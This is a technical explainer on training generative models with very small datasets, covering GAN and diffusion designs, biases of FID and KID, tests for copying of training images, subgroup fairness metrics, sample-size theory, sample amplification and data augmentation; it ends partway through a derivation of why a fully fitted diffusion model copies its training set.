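# Training generative models on very small datasets: data augmentation, subgroup weights and the limits of sample size

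## Generative models, small training sets and how results are judged

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. A model trained on photographs of faces, for instance, produces pictures of people who do not exist. Models can also be trained on music or on tables of brain measurements. The standard formal description treats the training examples as random draws from an unknown probability distribution, $P_{\text{data}}$, which assigns a probability to every possible example. Training adjusts the model until its own distribution, $P_{\text{model}}$, is close to $P_{\text{data}}$. The model then generates a new example by drawing at random from $P_{\text{model}}$.

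A training set is only a finite sample from $P_{\text{data}}$, and a small sample fits many distributions. A set of 200 faces, for example, fits the useless distribution that produces only those 200 faces. Researchers have studied training on small datasets mostly with images, and the most common measure of quality works only on images, so their results may not carry over to text, sound or tables of numbers.

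### How the two main designs work

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator takes a vector of random numbers, $z$, and turns it into an image, $G(z)$. The discriminator takes an image $x$ and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set and not from the generator. Both networks train on the same quantity, in which $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average:

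$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Updates to the discriminator raise $V$, and updates to the generator lower it. A discriminator that returns 0.9 for real images and 0.1 for generated ones gives a $V$ of about −0.21. If the generated images become so good that the discriminator can do no better than return 0.5 for every image, $V$ drops to about −1.39, and the generator can't lower it further.

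The generator never receives a training image and gets all its information about faces through the discriminator. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) showed that the discriminator overfits on a small dataset. It grows increasingly confident about the particular training images, its feedback to the generator becomes meaningless, and training diverges. GANs also suffer from mode collapse, in which the generator repeatedly produces a few good prototypes and loses the variety of the real data.

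A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To build a training case, the procedure takes a training image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (a random number from a bell curve for each pixel value):

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ ranges from a nearly clean picture to pure static. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the added noise $\epsilon$. The training loss is the squared difference between that prediction and $\epsilon$, averaged over images and noise levels. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure static, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a fraction of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until a clean image remains. This usually takes dozens to hundreds of steps.

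A diffusion model has no discriminator that could overfit, but it can memorize its training images. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the loss has an exact minimum for any finite training set, and that a model that reached it would generate only copies of those images.

The two designs tend to fail in different ways. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained a small diffusion model on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel pictures of animals and vehicles, and found that 483 of its 500 samples were near-copies of training images. Their thirteen GANs and variational autoencoders (another design, which compresses images and reconstructs them) were trained on 50 to 50,000 images and produced no copies. This doesn't show that the thirteen models were good, because a generator that has broken down does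 not copy either.

### What counts as a small dataset

The ranges in common use come from *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 230 papers on image generation. It defines limited data as 50 to 5,000 training examples and few-shot generation as 1 to 50. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets a text description of the target and no examples. The boundaries follow the sizes that experimenters have tended to use, so a model trained on 6,000 images can have the same problems as one trained on 5,000.

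A handful of datasets recur throughout this work. The collection of 70,000 faces in the last row gives a sense of the usual scale.

| Dataset | Contents | Images | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-shot Obama | portraits of Barack Obama | 100 | 256×256 |
| BreCaHAD | microscope images of breast cancer tissue | 162 | 1360×1024 |
| MetFaces | faces in paintings, drawings and statues from the Metropolitan Museum of Art | 1,336 | 1024×1024 |
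| AFHQ Dog | close-ups of dogs | 4,739 | 512×512 |
| FFHQ | photographs of human faces from Flickr | 70,000 | 1024×1024 |

Even 70,000 images is a small training set by current standards. Karras and colleagues estimate that a modern high-resolution GAN needs 100,000 to a million images, and text-to-image models are trained on hundreds of millions.

The count in such a table can mislead. Karras and colleagues cut 1,944 crops of 512×512 pixels from 162 tissue images, about twelve per image with some overlap, and trained on those. Cropping provides more training examples and is sensible for tissue, where texture matters more than layout. But crops from the same slide do not represent independent patients, so the dataset still contains at most 162 independent examples of whatever varies between patients or laboratories.

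A dataset can also be small in only some parts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 face photographs in a dataset show people over seventy. Those 100 form a subgroup, a part of the dataset that shares an attribute. If one model trains on all 1,000 images, what it learns from the other 900 about eyes, lighting and the general shape of a head also helps it generate older faces, but it can learn the features particular to older faces only from the 100. If training goes well, about one in ten generated faces will look over seventy, as in the data. Making each of the 100 images count nine times as much in training would give the two groups equal total weight (9 × 100 = 900), but it would not add any new older faces to the dataset.

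In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) built a larger version of the same situation. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they made a training set that was 90 percent women and 10 percent men, and a smaller reference set with equal numbers of each. They then asked how a model could use both sets and still generate men and women equally often.

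### Novelty and fidelity

An image classifier can be judged largely by the share of unseen images it labels correctly, but generative models have no equivalent measure. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates two properties that researchers often conflate under the word "generalization". Novelty is the model's ability to produce examples that are not copies of its training data, and it can be expressed as the share of such examples in the model's output. Fidelity is the quality of the generated examples and how accurately they follow the true distribution.

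Fidelity and novelty are each easy to achieve alone. A program that outputs random static has perfect novelty but no fidelity, and one that copies its training images has high fidelity but no novelty. Readers therefore can't judge a small-data model from a report that gives only one of the two.

Fidelity concerns the whole distribution, not just single images. A GAN with mode collapse may produce only ten different faces, all convincing and none copied from the training set. It still fails as a model of human faces because real faces vary much more, and a measure of fidelity has to account for this missing variety.

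### Measuring fidelity: FID and KID

The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Every image first passes through Inception, a neural network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs, and the calculation keeps the 2,048 numbers that come out of one of its last layers. These numbers, or features, respond to shapes, textures and objects more than to individual pixels. The next step computes the mean and the covariance matrix of the features in each set; the covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how it varies together with every other. With $m$ and $C$ for the generated images and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones,

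$$\text{FID}=\lVert m-m_w\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(C+C_w-2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The formula gives the distance between two multidimensional bell curves with those means and covariances. Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets agree in both. Heusel and colleagues checked the measure by damaging images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and found that FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. They computed it from 50,000 generated images. They also noted that it works only for images and used another measure for their experiments with text.

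FID is unreliable on small samples partly because it uses a covariance matrix of 2,048 features, and a few thousand images are too few to estimate the matrix's roughly 2.1 million distinct entries accurately. The estimate is also biased because FID can never be negative. When two sets come from the same distribution, the true distance is zero, so any estimation error raises the score. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) measured this bias by comparing the training and test images of CIFAR-10, which are real photographs from one source and should have a distance of about zero. With 10,000 images, FID was about 8.1 and still falling as more images were added.

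The bias in FID changes with the number of images, so scores from different sample sizes are not comparable. Karras and colleagues recomputed FID for their CIFAR-10 models as three rival groups had, using 10,000 generated images and 10,000 validation images, and got 7.01 for models that generate without class labels. With the usual 50,000 generated images and all the training images, their method had scored 5.33 before tuning and 2.92 after.

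Chong and Forsyth (2019) stress in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias also differs from one generator to another, so using the same sample size for every model does not guarantee a fair ranking. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which FID reliably ranks two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples. Repeating the measurement does not reveal the error, because the scores barely vary between repetitions but are all far from the true value.

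Their alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), uses the same Inception features but fits no bell curve to them. It computes a similarity score for pairs of images, then measures how much more alike two generated images or two real images are, on average, than a generated image and a real one. KID is zero if both sets come from the same distribution. With few images a KID estimate is noisy, but the errors go in both directions and average out, and one can estimate their size. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, KID was essentially zero at 2,000 images, where FID was still large.

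The results that Karras and colleagues report for their small datasets show how much this can matter. One model, trained from scratch on 1,336 museum faces with their method of augmenting the images that the discriminator receives, has an FID of 18.22. Another, trained on 4,739 dogs without that method, has a similar FID of 19.37. Their KIDs, in thousandths, differ fourfold, at 2.41 for the faces and 9.62 for the dogs. Faces and dogs are different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect this pattern if much of the FID for the smaller dataset is bias.

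The same group also simulated a generator that has learned nothing and simply copies random images from its training set. They drew training sets of various sizes from the 70,000 FFHQ faces, computed the copier's FID against all available real images, and averaged over 100 random draws for each size. With 20,000 or more training images, the copier's FID was negligible because a sample that large represents the full collection well. With 2,000 or fewer, the bias began to dominate the score. At 1,000 images, the copier's FID equalled that of the GAN the group had trained on 1,000 images with their augmentation method.

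Karras and colleagues concluded from the tie that, with 1,000 images, FID can no longer distinguish a generator that produces new faces from one that repeats the training images. The tie could also be read as good news, since the trained GAN matched the best score that 1,000 images seem to allow, but their conclusion is more cautious.

In that simulation, the real images used for comparison included 69,000 faces outside the training set. People with a truly small dataset don't have these extra images, and usually compare the generated images with the training images. This makes the problem worse, because a program that replays all 1,336 museum faces matches the reference almost perfectly and scores better than any model that generates new ones. Gu and colleagues also found that when a diffusion model copies a large share of its training data, its FID comes close to the best possible value.

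KID removes the bias that comes from sample size, but it does not detect copying, since a model that copies its training images perfectly also has a KID of about zero against them. Comparing against held-out real images is of limited help. Marion and Wu found that distances to the training images and to unseen test images stay nearly identical even as a model shifts from generating new images to copying, so novelty needs a separate test.

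### Measuring novelty: tests for copies

Most tests for copying first score the similarity between generated and training images, then use a threshold or ranking to decide whether copying occurred, as described in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026). The definition of similarity varies between tests.

The nearest-neighbour ratio works directly on pixels. For a generated image $x$ one finds the closest training image $x_{(1)}$ and the second closest $x_{(2)}$, and computes

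$$r(x)=\frac{\lVert x-x_{(1)}\rVert}{\lVert x-x_{(2)}\rVert}$$

An image counts as a copy if $r(x)$ is below 1/3. For example, a generated face at distance 2 from the nearest training face and 9 from the second nearest has a ratio of 0.22 and counts as a copy, but one at distances 6 and 9 has a ratio of 0.67 and does not. A new face should lie at roughly similar distances from several training faces, while a copy should lie very close to one of them. Gu and colleagues took the 1/3 threshold from earlier work, which had chosen it because it matched human judgements of what looks copied. It is still used, for example in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026).

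The ratio test misses some copies. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both, so the ratio is near 1 and the test does not flag it. Pixel distance is also sensitive to small shifts, so a copy that the model has moved sideways or mirrored may pass as new. This matters for models trained with flips and shifts, and it is why Gu and colleagues turned off data augmentation in their basic experiments.

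Other tests compare features instead of pixels. The most common one uses SSCD, a network trained to recognise copies of an image after edits such as cropping and recolouring. SSCD turns each image into a vector, and the test measures the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Following earlier work, Marion and Wu count a generated image as a copy if its similarity to any training image exceeds 0.6.

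That threshold came from diverse collections of photographs, but small datasets are often not diverse. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) uses training images that all show human embryos a few days old, which look much alike to a general-purpose network. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.85 after checking how known alterations to real images affected the scores and visually comparing generated images with their closest real counterparts. Switching to a network trained on medical data may not help. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* points out that general biomedical models learn high-level categories, whereas a copied scan is recognizable from the fine structure of one patient's anatomy.

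The choice of threshold is thus a judgement, and it can change the result. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) states that "memorization has no unique operational definition". The paper therefore repeats its analysis under stricter settings to check that the same trends hold, which is a reasonable minimum for such studies.

A copying score can also rise for reasons unrelated to copying. Good images of faces lie close to real faces, so a better model may appear to copy more. To check for this, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, replaced the training set with a test set the models had never encountered and recomputed the scores. Any score that stays high must reflect something other than copying, such as image quality or a lack of variety. Using a calibrated pixel distance on 100,000 images from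 each of 41 generators, they found strong evidence of exact copying in most models trained on CIFAR-10. For three collections of larger images they found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copies, though on two of them some models had reproduced the content of training images less exactly.

A test for copying can also use real images held out of training. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) divides the distance from a generated example to its nearest training example by the distance to its nearest held-out example. The ratio tends to fall below 1 if the model copies, and should fall below 1 about half the time if it does not. With the training and held-out groups matched in size and participant characteristics, the share of ratios below 1 was 0.498 for one network and 0.500 for another. The data were tables of brain measurements, so the test can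 be used on data other than images.

Majhi and Bagchi turned the comparison with held-out images into a formal statistical test. They pool the training images with an equal number of held-out images and measure how much more the generated images resemble the training half than the held-out half. Then they shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" at random and recompute the figure, repeating this 199 times. If the generated images did not depend on the training set, the true labels would give a more extreme value than every shuffle only 1 time in 200. Older tests lack such a reference and can wrongly detect copying. To show this, Majhi and Bagchi wrote a toy program that had no access to the training data but produced points crowded around the centre of the true distribution. Such points lie close to every real example, whether or not it was used for training. A well-known copying test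 classified the program as a strong copier, while the shuffling test correctly found no evidence of copying (p = 0.91).

Results on real generators were similar. The older test in its usual form flagged 10 of the 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing. Even with shuffling, a test based on how often the nearest real image belonged to the training set flagged 7. Those seven did lean towards their training images, so the test was right in a narrow sense, but that is different from copying them. A plain count of generated images that lie extremely close to a training image flagged none of the 24 and caught all four generators that did copy.

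Shuffling needs held-out images, and someone with only 162 tissue slides may not want to give up half of them. The share of samples that are copies also does not measure how many different training images have leaked. Of 500 samples from the diffusion model that Majhi and Bagchi trained on 200 images, 401 were copies, but they reproduced only 128 different images. The number of different images matters more to a patient who wants to know whether the model can reproduce their scan.

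### Scores for subgroups

All these measures average over a model's whole output, which can hide a bad result for a small group. In the earlier example of 1,000 faces, 100 of them of older people, the model might draw older faces badly, so that their average features are off by $\delta$. If older faces make up a tenth of the output, the overall mean shifts by only $0.1\,\delta$. The first term of the FID formula squares this shift, so it is one hundredth of what it would be for older faces alone. Averaging can hide copying in much the same way. If every generated older face is a copy and every other face is new, the overall copy rate is 10 percent, even though the rate for older faces is 100 percent.

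Choi and colleagues warn that an overall FID score may favour models with little or no correction for bias, because these models train on more data and make slightly better-looking images. In their own experiments, they computed a "balanced" FID against a version of CelebA with equal numbers of men and women, so that a model that mostly generated women would score worse.

They also measured the mix directly, with what they call the fairness discrepancy. A separate classifier looks at each image $x$ and estimates the probability of an attribute $u$, such as the gender of the person shown. One averages these probabilities over the reference images and over the generated images, and takes the distance between the two averages:

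$$f=\left\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[p(u\mid x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[p(u\mid x)]\,\right\rVert_2$$

If the classifier gives each image one label, the discrepancy is the distance between two sets of proportions. For a reference that is half men and half women and a model that generates 90 percent women, the shares are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and the discrepancy is about 0.57. If the model generated equal numbers of men and women, the discrepancy would be zero. The result depends on the choice of reference. Measured against a reference with the original 90 to 10 mix, the model that generates 90 percent women would have no discrepancy.

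The classifier's mistakes affect the result. Choi and colleagues' gender classifier was right 98 percent of the time on real photographs, and their classifier for four groups defined by gender and hair colour was right about 88 percent of the time. If a classifier mislabels 2 percent of the images in each of two groups, a model whose true share of the smaller group is 10 percent will appear to have 11.6 percent, because more images from the large group are counted in the small one than the other way round. Choi and colleagues add that a classifier may have blind spots on generated images, which differ from the real ones it trained on, and they suggest human checks.

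The main limit of the fairness discrepancy is that it only measures each group's share of the generated images. A model that generates the same older face five hundred times scores as well as one that generates five hundred different older people. Choi and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their own method, which makes the groups more balanced but reduces variation in other features of the images, because the additional members of the small group all derive from few examples. Group shares should therefore be reported with the quality, variety and number of copies within each group.

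With 100 real images in a group, FID is unusable. KID still works, but its margin of error is wide and should appear next to the score. Tests for copying also need adjusting. In one experiment, *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* trains a diffusion model on unequal numbers of cars and deer. The second-nearest training image to a generated car was sometimes a deer, which made the distances fluctuate and would have made the model seem to start copying cars earlier than it did. The paper therefore uses the second-nearest image from the same class only. Likewise, a generated older face's distance to the closest older face in the training set is meaningful only when compared with its distance to the second-closest older face.

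## Theory: what a few hundred samples can determine

Some limits on learning from a small dataset come from the dataset itself, so they apply to GANs, diffusion models and every other design. The simplest limit is on the number of directions in which the images can vary. A greyscale image of 64×64 pixels is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction in this space is a pattern of pixel changes, such as the whole picture getting brighter. Two images differ along one line, three lie in a plane, and 300 images of faces vary in at most 299 independent directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,797, the variance among the images is zero, however much real faces vary there. A model that produces the right variation in those directions must get it from something other than the images, for example a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar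 values.

*Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2025) analyzes a diffusion model whose network predicts noise as a weighted sum of the pixel values. The trained model samples images from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training set, plus a little extra variance in every direction. Apart from that faint noise, each generated image is a blend of training images. With fewer training images than dimensions, the model was much worse at removing noise from unseen images than from training images. Once there were more images than dimensions, the gap between its distribution and the true one shrank in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of images. The networks normally used in diffusion models showed a similar gap on real image data.

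The damage is milder than one would expect from the figure of 3,797, because some directions matter more than others. In photographs, a few directions, such as background colour and the placement of shadows, account for most of the variance, and the rest account for fine detail. If a direction's variance were inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the top 299 of the 4,096 directions would hold 99.8 percent of the total, compared with 7 percent if all directions varied equally. Merger and Goldt found that overfitting is less severe when the variance is concentrated in a few directions. They also found that stopping training early helps, because the model learns the directions with the least variance in the training set last, and those directions cause the overfitting.

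### How fast the error falls

The rank argument counts only straight-line directions. A more general question is how closely a sample of $n$ examples resembles the distribution it came from. One can measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which treats the two distributions as piles of sand and asks how far, on average, one must move the grains to turn the first pile into the second:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\lVert x-y\rVert$$

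Here $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing examples from $P$ with examples from $Q$, and "inf" picks the cheapest. Let $\hat P_n$ be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the $n$ sampled examples probability $1/n$ and everything else zero. This is the distribution of a program that only replays its training set. For data that fill $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 2, its expected distance from the truth shrinks at the rate

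$$\mathbb{E}\,[W_1(P_{\text{data}},\hat P_n)]\sim n^{-1/d}$$

up to a constant factor. The rate goes back to Dudley in 1968, and Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, extended it to much more general data. The reason is geometric. A ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has a volume proportional to $r^d$, so $n$ balls can cover the space only if $r$ is at least about $n^{-1/d}$. A typical new example therefore lies about that far from its nearest neighbour in the sample.

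For $d=20$, the factor $n^{-1/20}$ falls from 0.75 at 300 samples to 0.53 at 300,000, so a thousand times more data reduces the error by only about 29 percent. Halving the error would take $2^{20}$ times more data, or about 315 million samples instead of 300.

| Dimension $d$ | Error removed by going from 300 to 300,000 samples | Growth in sample size needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 32 times |
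| 10 | 50% | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | 29% | about 1 million times |
| 40 | 16% | about 1 trillion times |

The lower bound in Weed and Bach holds for every distribution concentrated on at most $n$ points, so choosing the 300 most representative faces would not improve the rate. To improve on that rate, a model has to spread probability to places between and beyond its training examples.

### Intrinsic dimension and smoothness

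The $d$ that matters is the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the data. Photographs of one rigid object on a turntable have an intrinsic dimension of one, the angle, whatever the resolution of the camera. If $d$ were the number of pixels, then at $d=4{,}096$ going from 300 to 300,000 samples would remove less than 0.2 percent of the error.

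Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from distances between neighbouring images. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$, so $d$ can be estimated from the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours. They got 7 to 13 for handwritten digits, 9 to 26 for the celebrity faces of CelebA, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 numbers each. The estimates vary with the number of neighbours used in the calculation. As a check, they had a GAN generate pictures of dogs with only 10 of its random inputs free to vary, and the estimates were near 10.

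They then trained classifiers to tell two breeds of dog apart in such artificial pictures. Raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 increased the number of training images needed for a given accuracy, while enlarging the pictures from 16×16 to 256×256 pixels made almost no difference. On real datasets the relationship was looser, and some of the accuracy curves crossed when training sets were small. The estimates of intrinsic dimension are also rough, because the method assumes that images are evenly spread within each neighbourhood. That assumption becomes less plausible as neighbours get further apart, so an estimate from only 300 images is unreliable.

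*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) proves an upper bound on a diffusion model's error that shrinks at about $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, given a suitable network and training procedure. The empirical distribution achieves the same rate, so the theorem does not guarantee that a diffusion model beats a program that replays its training images.

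Their experiment gives weaker support than the theorem. They trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 artificial images with an intrinsic dimension of at most 10 or at most 100, and FID was lower throughout for the images with dimension at most 10. But they computed each FID from 256 generated images, which is far too few. FID is still visibly biased with 10,000 generated images, and the bias may differ between the two kinds of image.

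The $n^{-1/d}$ rate describes the worst case, in which nothing is known about the distribution beyond its dimension. Real data may be easier to learn. If they form a few tight clusters, Weed and Bach show that the error at first falls like $n^{-1/2}$, so four times the data halves it. The slow rate sets in only once the sample is large enough to resolve differences inside the clusters. If the probability density is smooth, a model can safely fill the gaps between examples. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a known rate for diffusion models of about $n^{-(s+1)/(d+2s)}$, where $s$ is roughly the number of times the density can be differentiated, and $s=0$ gives the worst-case rate. With $d=20$, going from 300 to 300,000 samples removes 58 percent of the error when $s=2$, compared with 29 percent when $s=0$.

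The structure of the data can also matter more than these rates suggest. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024), the number of training examples that diffusion models needed to generalise grew only in proportion to the intrinsic dimension. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) surveys proofs that diffusion models can exploit low intrinsic dimension without being given its value. But someone with 300 images has to assume that the distribution is smooth or has the required structure, because they cannot confirm it from the images.

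### Sample amplification

These limits apply to learning a distribution. Producing a few more plausible samples from it is easier. Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) formalised this task as a game in *Sample Amplification*. An amplifier receives $n$ genuine samples from an unknown distribution and returns a larger set of $m$ samples. A verifier, who knows the true distribution but has not seen the original $n$ samples, tries to distinguish this set from $m$ genuine samples. The amplifier succeeds if no verifier can do so with probability above 2/3.

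They solved the problem for two families of distributions. If the distribution covers at most $k$ distinct items, an amplifier can turn $n$ samples into about $n+n/\sqrt{k}$, and no method can increase the number of extra samples by more than a constant factor. Amplification becomes possible once $n$ reaches about $\sqrt{k}$, whereas learning the distribution takes a number of samples proportional to $k$.

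The birthday paradox explains why. If 10,000 items are equally likely, a genuine sample of 300 contains about 4.5 pairs of identical items on average, give or take 2. The amplifier can add a second copy of an item that occurs once and shuffle the set. This adds only one pair, which is well within chance variation, although the amplifier has seen at most 300 of the 10,000 items. The method fails with only 30 samples, because about 96 percent of genuine samples of that size contain no repeats and the extra copy would stand out.

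The second family consists of Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions with a known covariance and an unknown mean. Here $n$ samples can be amplified to at most about $n+n/\sqrt{d}$. With $d$ = 4,096, the number of pixels in the small greyscale images, 300 samples would yield about five more, ignoring the constant factor, although learning the mean well enough would take thousands. The amplifier draws new points around the average of its samples and then slightly shifts the original ones. Without the shift, a verifier who knows the true mean could detect that the new points are centred on the average of the old ones instead.

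*On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the covariance is also unknown, the limit drops to about $n+n/d$. For 300 samples in 4,096 dimensions, that is less than one extra sample. Real images do not follow a bell curve, so these numbers indicate scale and are not predictions for faces.

The extra samples also lack the novelty that matters for a generative model. In the example with 10,000 items, every added item is a copy. The enlarged set passes the verifier's test only because the verifier has not seen the original samples. Axelrod and colleagues point out that if the verifier sees them, amplifying becomes as hard as learning. This harder case is the relevant one when testing a generator for copying, because such tests compare its output with the training set.

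The extra samples also add no information to the real data. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) proved this in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* for Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity $\theta$. If a generator depends only on a real sample $X$, then given $X$, the probability of any generated set $S$ does not depend on $\theta$. The joint likelihood of $X$ and $S$ is therefore the likelihood of $X$ times a factor without $\theta$. That factor disappears when one differentiates the log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$, so $I_{X,S}(\theta)=I_X(\theta)$.

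Suppose someone estimates the average age in a population from 300 photographs, trains a generator on them and adds 3,000 generated faces. Applying the usual formula to all 3,300 images would give a margin of error 3.3 times smaller, but the estimate would be no more certain than before. The theorem does not cover a generator pretrained on other photographs, which can bring in information from outside the sample.

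Physicists use "amplification" differently, and their results can seem to contradict this. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026), a model amplifies a dataset if a large generated set lies closer to the true density than the training set does. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (2024) quotes an experiment with particle showers, the cascades that particles set off in a detector. A network trained on 1,000 simulated showers matched the main distributions about as well as a set of up to 50,000 simulated showers did. This gain is possible because the model is compared with the raw training sample. If the true density is smooth, a model that smooths over gaps in the sample can come closer to it. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias. Generating more samples removes the random error of the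 generated set, but the error from the generator's own flaws and its finite training set remains.

### Augmentation as an assumption of symmetry

Data augmentation also enlarges a dataset without collecting anything. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) explains when this helps. The transformations, such as leaving an image alone and mirroring it, must form a group $G$, so that combining or undoing them gives another transformation in $G$. Augmentation assumes that the true distribution is symmetric under $G$, meaning that an image and its transformed version are equally probable. Training on randomly transformed images amounts to replacing the loss on each image with its average over all the transformations.

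For any quantity $f$ that one computes from data $X$, let $\bar f$ be its average over the transformed versions. If the symmetry holds exactly, $\bar f$ has the same mean as $f$, so the averaging introduces no bias, and the variance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X)=\operatorname{Var}\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)\right]$$

The last term is the variation between an image and its own transformed versions. It can't be negative, so averaging can only reduce the variance.

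Suppose we estimate the share of portraits lit from the left using 300 portraits, and the true share is 50 percent. The estimate has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. Adding a mirrored copy of each portrait makes the estimate exactly 50 percent, because every portrait then counts once as lit from the left and once as lit from the right. If the true share is 70 percent, the estimate with mirroring is still 50 percent, which is wrong by 20 points, while the estimate without mirroring would typically be off by less than 3 points. A model that learns from the mirrored portraits as if they were real will also light half of its faces from the right, instead of 30 percent. Whether this error appears in generated images depends on how training applies the augmentation.

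When a symmetry is only approximate, Chen and colleagues bound the bias from augmentation by the Wasserstein distance between the quantity computed on original and on transformed data. Augmentation removes more variance when the dataset is small, so it can help even if the data are less symmetric. With 300 portraits, mirroring improves the estimate of the share lit from a given side if the true share is between about 47 and 53 percent. With 30,000 portraits, the range is about 49.7 to 50.3 percent.

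Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Estimating Probability Divergences under Invariances*, found that an exact symmetry cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of the group's size. Mirroring has a group of size two, so it makes 300 images equivalent to at most 600, which lowers the Wasserstein error by about 3 percent at $d=20$. Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, help more because they also improve the exponent of the rate. No symmetry helps estimate quantities that its transformations leave unchanged. For example, a mirrored portrait shows the same person at the same age, so mirroring 300 portraits adds no new people or ages to the data.

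The result of Dale and colleagues also applies to mirrored images, which are computed from the originals and so add no Fisher information. The drop in variance comes from the assumption of symmetry, which is knowledge from outside the dataset. In an extreme case from Chen and colleagues, a bell curve is known to be symmetric around zero, so its mean is zero and no data are needed to find it.

When the data lack the symmetry that augmentation assumes, the augmented data follow a different distribution from the original. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, describe the augmented distribution as the closest symmetric distribution to the true one. Rotating handwritten digits causes this problem, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

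They also propose a test that transforms a random half of the images, trains a classifier to tell the two halves apart, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. An accuracy near 50 percent suggests that the symmetry holds. If all the originals are upright and the transformations are rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the best possible accuracy is 87.5 percent, because a quarter of the transformed images stay upright.

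On a small dataset, the test can catch only large violations. With 150 held-out portraits, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If 70 percent of the portraits were lit from the left, the best possible classifier would reach 60 percent accuracy, which is probably detectable. With a share of 53 percent it would reach only 51.5 percent, which is too close to the 50 percent expected by chance to detect with this sample.

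## Theory: why a fully fitted diffusion model copies its training set

As Gu and colleagues described, a diffusion model's training loss is lowest when the model only copies its training set. This problem adds to the limits that apply to every generative model. A short calculation shows why it occurs.

Let the training images be $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Dividing a noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ gives $x=x_i+s\,\epsilon$, where the noise level $s=\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ runs from almost zero to very large. A network that predicts the noise $\epsilon$ also predicts the clean image, because $x_i=x-s\,\epsilon$. We can therefore treat the network as a denoiser $D(x,s)$, which takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns an estimate of the clean image.

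With the right noise, any training image could have produced a given $x$. The probability density of that noise is proportional to $e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2s^2}$. The denoiser has to return a single answer for $x$, so the loss at $x$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2s^2}\,\lVert D-x_i\rVert^2$$

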